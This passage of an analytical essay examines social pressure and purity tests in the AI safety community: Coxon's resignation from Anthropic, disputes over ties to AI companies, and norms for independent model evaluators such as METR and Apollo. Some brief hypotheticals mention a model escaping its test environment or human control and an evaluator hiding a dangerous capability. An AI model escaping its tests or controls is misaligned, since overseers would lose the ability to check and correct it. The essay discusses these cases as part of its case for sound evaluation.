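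### Whether researchers should speak out anyway

In the LessWrong discussion, Soares asked that safety researchers who discuss their work on podcasts briefly mention, if they believe it, that the race is reckless and that it would be better if everyone stopped. He said several elected officials had told him they noticed that company staff never say this. If a company punished an employee for saying it, he thought the employee should consider leaving and explaining why.

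Nanda disagreed, partly because he did not think a ban was politically feasible. He also doubted that a few more names would matter when Geoffrey Hinton had already spoken out, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 company employees called for everyone to stop. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them about decisions they could influence. He preferred to argue inside the company, and Soares agreed that this was probably even better for researchers with no public profile. But Soares thought it left the public with the false impression that scientists had things under control.

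The employees' letter of July 2026 suggests that many employees will speak about the danger when doing so is respectable. It doesn't refute Nanda, because it stopped short of calling for a halt and had the companies' approval.

Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. But in the computer model by Centola and colleagues, a few stubborn opponents did less to weaken a norm than general knowledge of how few people supported it. If companies work similarly, an anonymous staff poll might have more effect than interviews in which a dozen employees speak out.

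### Elmore and the EA Forum's moderators

Elmore was active in effective altruism for a decade. She organised a group at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation linked to the movement. She says that campaigning for a pause forced her to quit that job and eventually led to her losing the community. According to her, the EA Forum's moderators reprimanded her "for being upset about many of you being the problem". She took this to mean she could not make her case if it made people feel bad, and she mostly stopped commenting. She notes that the forum had featured one of her posts that same week.

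She does not quote the reprimand, so her account doesn't show which words the moderators objected to or what reason they gave. They have usually cited civility in other cases. The EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* include a three-month ban for a user who stayed rude after a warning, and reminders to assume good faith and not sneer. In one thread, a moderator wrote that questioning someone's motives "immediately becomes personal", but did not say it was always irrelevant.

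Even if the moderators apply such rules fairly, the rules restrict Elmore more than her opponents. Someone defending a job at Anthropic can talk about research and influence, but Elmore largely argues that people take these jobs for money, status and friends, and she can hardly do that without questioning their motives. The moderators know that civility rules can exclude critics. When they banned a user who mostly posted attacks on perceived groupthink, one of them worried about making the forum "more like an echo chamber", but thought trolls would otherwise overrun it.

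Readers have not punished Elmore consistently. She complained that two of her later posts had been "downvoted to hell", but a June 2025 comment accusing the movement of a "serious courage problem", in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, had a score of 39 in an archived copy. She also cut herself off from part of the community by announcing that she would not be friends with company staff.

### Caught between two standards

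The same person can be too outspoken for one group and too timid for another. A company researcher who calls for a halt on a podcast may lose permission to give interviews, while Soares may accuse one who says nothing of misleading the public. ControlAI has had similar trouble. Potential donors steered it towards safer subjects than extinction, but when it campaigned on a safer subject, deepfakes, Habryka called the campaign misleading and suspected its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone.

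Elmore's supporters can face this too. One man, who had worked with a member of her team on a project promoting grassroots lobbying of Congress, told her that her tone was driving away sympathetic people. She accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable.

Pressure to conform draws people towards a fixed level of outspokenness, while outbidding keeps raising the level needed to stand out. Suppose that outspokenness runs from 0 to 10 and that officials and funders are most comfortable with a 3. Someone who starts at 7 and moves halfway towards them each year will be at 5, then 4, then 3.5, with less reason to move each time. Going below 3 has no benefit, because a safety funder has little reason to support a policy researcher who says that AI is harmless. With outbidding, a person who wants to stand out has to go beyond whoever is currently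 the strictest. If that person is at 7, the next must be at 8 and the one after that at 9.

Outside events can still change what counts as respectable. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, about six members of Congress came through one of his meetings and asked how much time they had and what to do, though he had not softened his views.

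### What each side can take away

The companies and large funders control most of the jobs and money, while strict critics mainly control their own approval.

| What a person could lose | Who could take it away | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| A job, or permission to speak | AI companies | Tegmark's contact feared for his career |
| A grant | Funders | Elmore says Open Philanthropy rejected her for Anthropic's sake |
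| Access to officials | Officials and their advisers | Experts warned Alfour that politicians would not listen |
| A place on the forum | Moderators and voters | Elmore reports a reprimand |
| A good reputation | Anyone with an audience | Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout |
| Friendship | Friends | Elmore refuses to befriend company staff |

The example about grants is an accusation by Elmore, who says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and that it lied to her because it serves Anthropic's interests. She offers no evidence of this motive. One forum user pointed out that a funder may turn a group down because it strongly opposes the group or because it thinks the group falls just short of its standard.

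Strict campaigners have some money, and Elmore counts the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her backers. But PauseAI US had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Young researchers who offend Elmore can still apply for nearly every job in the field, while offending the main funder and the companies leaves far fewer jobs open to them.

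Losing friends can hurt more than losing a grant, especially in Berkeley, where colleagues may also be housemates. But the threat of losing a critic's friendship works only on people who value it, and a well-paid engineer at OpenAI may never have heard of Elmore.

Outsiders can also see one kind of penalty more easily than the other. Thousands of people can read an insult on X, but hardly anyone hears when a funder refuses a grant or a press office blocks an interview. Anyone who judges the community by its public quarrels will therefore tend to overestimate the pressure to be strict and underestimate the pressure to be respectable.

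## What strictness costs and what it protects

Strict critics control few jobs and little money, but their disapproval can change what people do. It could cut the AI safety community off from people inside AI companies, lead members to hide their ties, or put off newcomers. It could also keep the community honest about an industry that employs many of its members' friends. The evidence for these effects varies a lot in quality, and some of the best-known examples are about something else.

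### Losing people who know the companies

An outsider can test a finished model and read what a company publishes, but she can't hear what its staff say to each other informally. If the community shunned everyone who took a company job, fewer people who care about safety would be able to report on the companies later. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests what the public might lose.

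Coxon, then 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In his resignation post on X, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the post passed 115 million views within days and that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

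He revealed hardly any secrets. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only saying in public what researchers say in private. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, though he expected a race to make companies cut corners. His testimony was mostly about his colleagues' beliefs, which outsiders can't report however well they understand the technology.

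Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed Coxon up. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Samuel Marks, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A reporter for Fortune (2026) thought Hubinger's quick agreement underscored how serious the warning was. If critics had already persuaded Hubinger and Marks to quit, fewer people inside the company could have confirmed Coxon's account. But the two were responding to his departure, so the episode supports having some people leave and others stay.

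Far fewer people would probably have listened to Coxon if he had never worked at an AI company. He had barely any online presence, and well-known outsiders had been giving the same warning for years. But a company job doesn't guarantee an audience. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares him with more senior people who left earlier. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly a million in two days. Sharma's letter was also vaguer, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* joked that he had expressed deep concern for "something".

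Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres by September 2026. He also raises a less flattering possibility, an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to both true and false claims, so the number of views doesn't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

His effect on events is just as hard to isolate. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and within a week Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that Altman then ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing safety, but it leaves open whether OpenAI had planned the delay anyway. It probably had, since Nolan reported a day or two after Coxon's post that the date had slipped towards 2027. Coxon did keep some of the attention.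 IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reports that by October he was proposing AI rules for New York City.

#### Whether moral pressure made him leave

The Hindustan Times profile gives two reasons to doubt that it did. Coxon says he decided on his own and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. He had also kept working on pretraining at OpenAI after a friend urged him to give it up because it could endanger the world.

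On the other hand, Jacob Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and he noticed when safety staff such as Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that he chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety and moved into safety research a week before he quit. The community's arguments and examples seem to have influenced him, while a direct moral appeal failed. But this is one man's recollection, mostly from interviews he gave after becoming famous, and newspapers would not cover an engineer who left quietly because her friends disapproved.

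A lasting ban on former company staff would have a clearer cost. Joe Benton, who had represented the UK alongside Coxon at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Under such a ban, METR could not have hired him. Coxon himself would fail a strict enough test, because he still held shares in OpenAI when he resigned. In November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

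Companies, as well as critics, can deprive the public of informed insiders. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and Zvi's *AI #190* complains that the company gave no good explanation.

### Hiding ties and views

People can also stay in a community and hide whatever it would punish. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference because of social pressure. False enforcement is an aggressive form of this, but nodding along also counts. A person who keeps quiet about her Anthropic shares is hiding a fact rather than a preference, though she may be responding to the same pressure.

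When enough people hide what they really think, the group misjudges its own opinion. Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt a rule against company funding. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once two others have, and the other seven will speak once three, four, and so on up to nine others have. The first researcher speaks, nobody follows, and the rule seems to have nine supporters. Now suppose one of the pair who needed two others to speak first needs only one. She joins the first researcher, the other member of the pair follows, and soon all ten have spoken. An anonymous poll would have found ten doubters in both cases.

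#### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have given critics an apparent example. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired she was not the expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

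Critics found this hard to believe. Daniela Amodei is married to a co-founder of the movement's largest funder. Her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. One Anthropic employee agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own, and said the company was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company.

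Even so, Daniela Amodei would be falsifying a preference only if she privately still identified with effective altruism, and nobody has shown that. Critics quoted a 2017 wedding page on which she and her husband said they were excited about it, but people can change their minds in eight years. She also had other reasons to keep her distance. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged the movement's reputation, and many people in the AI industry blamed effective altruism for the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. An executive may also want to avoid giving a journalist a label.

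Most of these pressures come from outside AI safety. Investors or officials might think less of Anthropic for its ties to effective altruism. The strictest safety critics also dislike those ties, but it is the effective altruists they think less of. The episode is therefore fair evidence that people play down ties that have become embarrassing, but poor evidence that purity tests make them do it. One critic also said the evasion made them trust Anthropic less to be honest when more was at stake.

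Better evidence would be a case in which a researcher hid a job or a grant from safety colleagues because she feared their reaction. The public quarrels over company work have not produced a clear case, but the public wouldn't know about cases where the concealment succeeded.

### Why the field is insular

Communities that test their members' loyalty tend to become insular, as do communities whose members are in a hurry, live in the same few cities and depend on the same donors.

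Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety produce and spread ideas. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, says they looked at web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student may join a discussion group, read the books it recommends, take a job at an AI company, and do research on questions she first read about on the forums. She can absorb the community's assumptions without anyone testing her loyalty. The study is qualitative and concentrates on this one community, so it can describe how people come to think alike but can't show that AI safety is more insular than other young fields.

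Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped who had co-written papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

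The 83.1% figure exaggerates the division. The network contains 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them count as mixed because their papers used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own field. These percentages are consistent with the 83.1% if its calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author. The 83.1% would then cover only collaborations between specialists and exclude the half of the network most likely to connect the two fields.

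Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and concluded that contact depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration doesn't come from the division between safety and ethics. Their figures on distance are better evidence of separation. Co-author chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The separation seems real but modest, at least in conference papers. The data exclude blog posts, where much safety research appears.

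#### What keeps people apart

Co-authorship data can't show why people don't work together. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about their use of research on human subjects, and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to value human-subjects research less. The main barriers were a lack of time, money and access to participants, along with disagreements about method. The survey covered practical and methodological barriers but not loyalty, so it can't rule out loyalty as a reason.

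The people Transformer interviewed gave similar reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. They tended to say they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for those places, or were too busy.

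The network that Transformer describes includes AI company researchers, who are friends and partners of people at the non-profits, while many academics with no company ties remain outside it. Speed, friendship and shared funders explain this pattern better than loyalty tests do, because a loyalty test aimed at AI companies would exclude their employees.

Some people want to screen for commitment. In a discussion about student groups, one organiser worried that offering research projects to students who hadn't first taken an AI safety course would attract people who mainly wanted to make AI more capable. A course requirement might keep some of them out, but it would also turn away students who might have come to care about safety by working on it. The organiser was replying to someone who apparently saw no need for the requirement, so it wasn't a settled rule.

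### Recruits and allies who stay away

The evidence on lost recruits is the weakest, because researchers have mostly questioned people who joined. *Big Picture AI Safety* states that all its interviewees already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could threaten human survival. There seems to be no survey of people who considered the field and went elsewhere.

A few people have described such losses. During the argument over whether it was fair to quote the wedding page, someone who recruits for effective altruist organisations wrote that a fair number of candidates had declined leadership jobs for reasons such as not wanting forum users to criticise their personal lives. This is useful evidence about harsh scrutiny, but these candidates were worried about their privacy, not about whether others would think them committed enough.

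*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that hostility between safety and ethics researchers confuses newcomers and crowds out people with mixed or uncertain views. The claim is plausible, but the study compared what the two fields write about across 3,550 papers and did not measure how many people the hostility drives away.

The field does not seem short of applicants. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The field could still be losing particular kinds of people, such as experienced managers or established academics. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their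 religion". That suspicion could have come from the field's ideas as easily as from its strictness.

The field may also have missed potential allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the community warned about AI's dangers before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action. Strict demands could make such a coalition harder to build, but a friendly group that talked only to other experts would also struggle to build one.

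### What strictness protects

Strict critics worry most about capture, in which people who set out to restrain AI companies end up serving them. This can happen without bribery. One effective altruist described how an organisation might hire well-connected people who care less about extinction, and they might slightly change its culture. The most worried staff would then leave, changing the culture further, until the organisation had influence but no longer wanted to use it for its original purpose. This is selective exit in reverse, because the strictest members leave first. A group that requires commitment to its purpose when hiring is less likely to begin this process.

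Former OpenAI staff have described more direct pressure. One told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. These anonymous accounts are good reasons to want researchers outside the companies, but they don't show that outsiders have to shun company staff to stay independent.

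Sacrifice can also make a warning more credible. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and anyone who dismisses talk of extinction as marketing has to explain why he gave up shares to say it. Some supporters of faster AI development still called his exit part of a coordinated plot.

An advocacy group that refused money from Anthropic shareholders would be easier to believe, though it would have less to spend. In an argument about Anthropic and effective altruism, one commenter thought that people sympathetic to the movement might hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another replied that outsiders could reasonably discount the movement's policy proposals while it hoped to benefit from that wealth, and that rivals such as OpenAI had an incentive to point this out.

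Strict critics also want to make responsibility clear, so they hold people responsible for their own work. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Ngo objected to this excuse. If everyone may use it, nobody in particular is responsible for the race.

Disapproval is also one of the few ways outsiders can counter the financial rewards. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares on 19 November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The day before, the centre had led the release of the "misanthropic statement", which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, eventually signed. The sale was still the largest of its kind ever, so the statement did not visibly deter investors. It may have more influence on young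 researchers who want the laureates' respect, but if only those researchers leave, the company keeps its less cautious staff.

#### The argument for a fixed rule

The best argument for strictness is that people can't easily tell how much money, friendship or ambition has changed their judgement. If they decide case by case whether their own ties are harmless, they are relying on that judgement when it is least reliable. A rule they accepted in advance avoids this problem. It will exclude some people who would have done good work, but the community can recruit others. The community may be unable to recover if an evaluator swayed by such ties approves a system that escapes human control.

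Someone who favours tolerance could reply that the excluded researcher might have spotted the fault, so the harm from excluding her might be just as hard to undo. The argument also supports a fixed standard much better than one that keeps getting stricter. If ambition distorts people's judgement about their own ties, it can also distort their judgement about how strict others should be.

### Why nobody has measured the balance

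Suppose a charity that tests AI models adopts a rule that keeps out five people who would have softened their findings and twenty who would have been honest. The rule does more good than harm only if, on average, each of the five would have done more than four times as much harm as each of the twenty would have done good. That may be true when a finding decides whether a company can release a dangerous model, but it is much less likely for routine work.

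Nobody knows these numbers for any real organisation. The people a rule excludes are hard to find, and its main benefit is preventing misleading reports, which are hard to count because they were never written. Organisations also choose their own rules, so a strict group that publishes tougher findings may have attracted tougher people.

Researchers could still measure some of the separate effects. To learn what Coxon gained from his past and his sacrifice, they could show the same warning to randomly chosen groups of readers and vary the description of the speaker: he had never worked at an AI company, still worked at one, had left with his shares, or had left without them. Training programmes could ask people why they turned down a place and what they did instead. To look for capture, reviewers could grade safety evaluations without knowing who wrote them, then compare the grades for authors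 with and without company ties.

Even with all these results, someone would still have to decide how many recruits it is worth losing to prevent one softened report. The answer depends on how likely that report is to allow a catastrophe, and people who disagree about strictness often disagree about that likelihood too.

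## Norms that keep credibility without closing the community

Organisations have to make decisions about ties to AI companies before anyone has counted the honest recruits that a strict rule excludes. METR must decide whose donations to accept, and a funder must decide whether it matters that an applicant's husband works at OpenAI. Six norms could help them stay independent without driving out everyone who has such a tie. Some organisations already follow parts of these norms, but nobody has tested whether they slow a purity spiral, so the case for each depends mainly on the mechanism it is expected to interrupt.

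### Conduct and stated commitments

Critics who run out of offenders can make their demands stricter by targeting the offenders' friends. That stops working if the community judges people by their actions and promises and ignores their associations. PauseAI appealed to part of this norm when it accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on character. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about a long post that called Anthropic untrustworthy, and asked critics to name a standard of behaviour and compare Anthropic with it. The post's writer replied that a blunt verdict can be accurate when enough facts support it. That is true, but Anthropic can answer the charge that it dropped a written pledge much more easily than the charge that it is untrustworthy.

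Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles that would apply the same idea to research. Researchers would, for example, report failed experiments, match the strength of each claim to the evidence, and commission at least one independent attempt to break any major safety claim. A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, using only the paper and any materials it links to, so a team at OpenAI would face the same questions as a team at a charity.

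In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8%, and he classified the papers alone. If hardly anyone checks the claims, readers may decide whether to trust a paper by who employs its authors. A code requiring these checks would burden whoever adopts it first, because their rivals could go on publishing faster with less checking.

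The norm of judging people by their conduct fails when outsiders can't see that conduct. A safety researcher at Anthropic works under confidentiality, so her employer's record may be the best evidence outsiders have about her work. Her promises are also weak evidence unless someone later checks whether she kept them.

### Disclosure and recusal

The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath were angry partly because they learned about OpenAI's role so late. If people disclose their financial ties, including shares, and their close relationships before critics do, critics have less to expose and gain less standing by exposing it. The community can also ask people to recuse themselves from decisions that a tie could affect, which is a milder request than ending the tie.

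Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from directly covering that company, though the reporter may write about the wider industry. Coefficient Giving forbids staff to trade in companies on a restricted list, and encourages anyone who might join a board to consider observing its meetings instead. Navaie's code would require researchers to disclose any access they had that an independent team repeating the work would lack.

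Individuals can disclose conflicts of interest informally. The LessWrong commenter who criticised the post about Anthropic also defended a biotech firm that its writer had attacked. He disclosed that he was friends with the firm's founders and that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Readers could discount his opinion without anyone excluding him.

Recusal gets difficult in a small field. If half the people qualified to judge a grant have a close tie to the company it concerns, and a funder picks three qualified people at random, the chance that none of the three has a tie is only one in eight. Recusal is harder still for a major donor. A magazine can replace a reporter who has a conflict of interest, but nobody can take over Dustin Moskovitz's decisions about his own fortune.

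Disclosure can also give a hostile reader a list of targets. If honest people lose friends or grants over what they disclose, others will keep quiet. The disclosure norm therefore depends on readers treating a disclosed tie as a reason to take care over a particular decision, not as an offence.

### Terms agreed in advance

After Matthew Barnett left Epoch, his critics and defenders argued about what he owed its donors. A grant or contract could have settled much of that beforehand. It might, for example, bar staff from building a business on the group's unpublished data for one year after leaving, and require them to tell the group before starting a company in the same field. "Betrayal" would then mean breaking those terms. Someone who wanted stricter terms could propose them for the next grant, but couldn't apply them to people who never agreed to them.

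Jason was thinking of governments' limits on former officials when he discussed Barnett on the EA Forum. AI companies are starting to write similar terms for outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for independent assessors that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

A contract favours whoever drafts it, and the secret agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic are a reason to make any terms public and to protect the right to criticise. Courts may also refuse to enforce a ban on working elsewhere, as California courts usually do. A funder that demands too much will deter sceptical forecasters. It is also hard to write terms that cover future events, since someone drafting a forecasting grant in 2022 could hardly have foreseen Mechanize.

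### Fixed thresholds and graduated penalties

Chris Leong accused Mechanize's founders of burning a commons of trust. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied physical commons, such as the pastures, forests and irrigation channels that villagers share. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features of communities that had managed such resources successfully for generations. One is graduated sanctions, meaning that the penalty for breaking a rule depends on how serious the offence is and on circumstances such as whether the person has done it before.

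First penalties in these communities were often surprisingly small. Ostrom argued that most people obey a rule as long as they believe most others do. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and the neighbours that the monitoring works. A ruinous fine on a farmer who took extra water once during a severe drought may convince him that the rules are unjust and make him less willing to follow them.

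An organisation that tests AI models could adopt a scale like this one:

| Conduct | First time | If repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to disclose a friend at the company | Private reminder and a corrected report | Public correction |
| Hiding shares in the company | Public correction, a new test by someone else, and no more work on that company | Dismissal |
| Softening a finding to please the company | Dismissal and a review of earlier reports | No further work as an evaluator |
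| Having once worked at the company, and saying so | No penalty | No penalty |

A scale like this interrupts outbidding, because a member can't gain standing by demanding that someone be dismissed for forgetting to disclose a friendship when everyone has already agreed that the penalty is a reminder. The thresholds can still change in response to new facts, such as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. The organisation could review the thresholds once a year and apply any change only to later conduct.

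Ostrom's communities had advantages the AI safety community lacks. They knew who belonged, the people who lived under the rules helped make them, and there was an easy way to settle disputes. On X, nobody controls the size of a penalty. If 2,000 people each post one mild rebuke, each may feel they were restrained, but the target receives all 2,000. Graduated penalties are therefore much more practical for an employer, a funder or a moderated forum than for the community as a whole.

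They also assume that the community can survive a first offence. A village can recover from one night of stolen water, but if an evaluator hides a model's dangerous ability just before a company releases it, the community may not survive to punish a second offence. This is why the scale starts with dismissal for softening a finding.

### Freedom not to condemn

False enforcement grows when people treat silence as a sign of guilt. A group can interrupt it by agreeing that nobody has to denounce a colleague's job, sign a statement or end a friendship to stay in good standing. Members could still criticise anyone they liked.

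No AI safety organisation seems to have adopted a rule for keeping credibility without closing the community, but *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) addresses the same concern in a related dispute. To reduce hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, it recommends "broad church" collaborations across disciplines, institutions in which different teams handle different concerns, testing disputed claims where possible, and giving the public more say in decisions about AI products.

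To address condemnation, Bristow and colleagues also want people to act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side. This helps when members keep quiet because each wrongly believes that nobody else shares their doubts. Bristow and colleagues base their advice on research into political conflict and on the quarrels over climate change and COVID-19, and they did not test it on AI researchers.

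Even people who want reconciliation can ask others to declare their views. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier essay that Thorburn worked on, reports that some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. That point is reasonable to debate, but requiring the acknowledgment as a condition for working together would add another test of allegiance.

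Silence can be a failing when a person has a duty to speak. An evaluator who finds that a model can escape its test environment must report it, and a leader who privately distrusts a company may mislead followers by praising its safety team. The norm should protect people from having to judge their colleagues' affiliations without excusing them from reporting danger when that is their job.

### A way back

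An engineer who leaves OpenAI gives up a large salary and perhaps some friends. If the safety community has promised to shun her permanently, she gains nothing from it by leaving. Letting people return gives her a reason to leave. It also limits selective exit, because members who drift away after a quarrel or a change of mind can come back later with what they have learned.

METR followed this norm when it hired Joe Benton from Anthropic. Elmore, despite her harshness, offers help to anyone who wants to quit an AI company. The community should also readmit people who once thought the danger exaggerated and now take it seriously. Requiring returners to denounce their old colleagues would bring back the demand to condemn, so it is better to require honest answers about what they did.

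An easy return also makes the company job more attractive. A careerist can collect shares for three years knowing that a respectable charity will hire him afterwards. Another problem is that a researcher who moves straight from a company to an evaluator may test her own old work. A waiting period before she tests her former employer reduces that problem, but the field moves so fast that her knowledge may be out of date by the end of it.

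### Evaluators need access and independence

An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, and the public has little reason to believe the results if the company can influence them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, and no uniform rules for either.

METR depends on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. But it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Its rule on donations used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to gifts from individual company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the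 gifts stayed below half of its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR's threshold has therefore risen, which is one sign of a purity spiral. But METR has also been working more closely with the companies, which an organisation trying to look purer than its rivals would avoid. It can also afford to be strict, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

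Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should generally receive a fair market price from the organisations they work for, as they would in larger and older industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in those organisations.

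To compare the two policies, consider what a harsh report could cost an evaluator:

expected loss = (fall in the chance of a new contract × its value) + (fall in the chance of further access × its value)

Suppose a new contract is worth 10 units to an evaluator, further access is worth 20, and a harsh report lowers the chance of each by 30 percentage points. The evaluator then expects a harsh report to lose it 3 units in fees and 6 in access. METR's rule removes only the loss in fees. Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result removes neither loss, because the company can still read this year's report before it decides on next year's contract. If the company promised two years of access and couldn't withdraw it early, the expected loss of access would disappear until the promise was close to running out.

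An evaluator that refuses payment and relies on donations from people who fear AI may face some pressure to find danger. It may also struggle to match company salaries, which Barnes said made it harder for METR to grow.

#### Whether access has softened METR's findings

METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the sample size and wording of a survey that Anthropic relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so a harsh review evidently did not end the relationship. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and outsiders would not know if METR had softened any findings.

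Access has come with conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw partway through for any reason and could remove non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR has long been wary of overstating its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without the formal access commitments that it thought evaluators should have.

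#### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access an employee has, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, several large companies made a voluntary agreement at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters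 had reported that Anthropic wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so it seems to have conceded some of that control.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and that it compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its inspectors to leave.

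SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish, though Anthropic may relax this requirement after the review. This resembles graduated sanctions in reverse, with trust growing in steps, except that the company decides whether each step has gone well. Accenture's business ties to Anthropic raise a different problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

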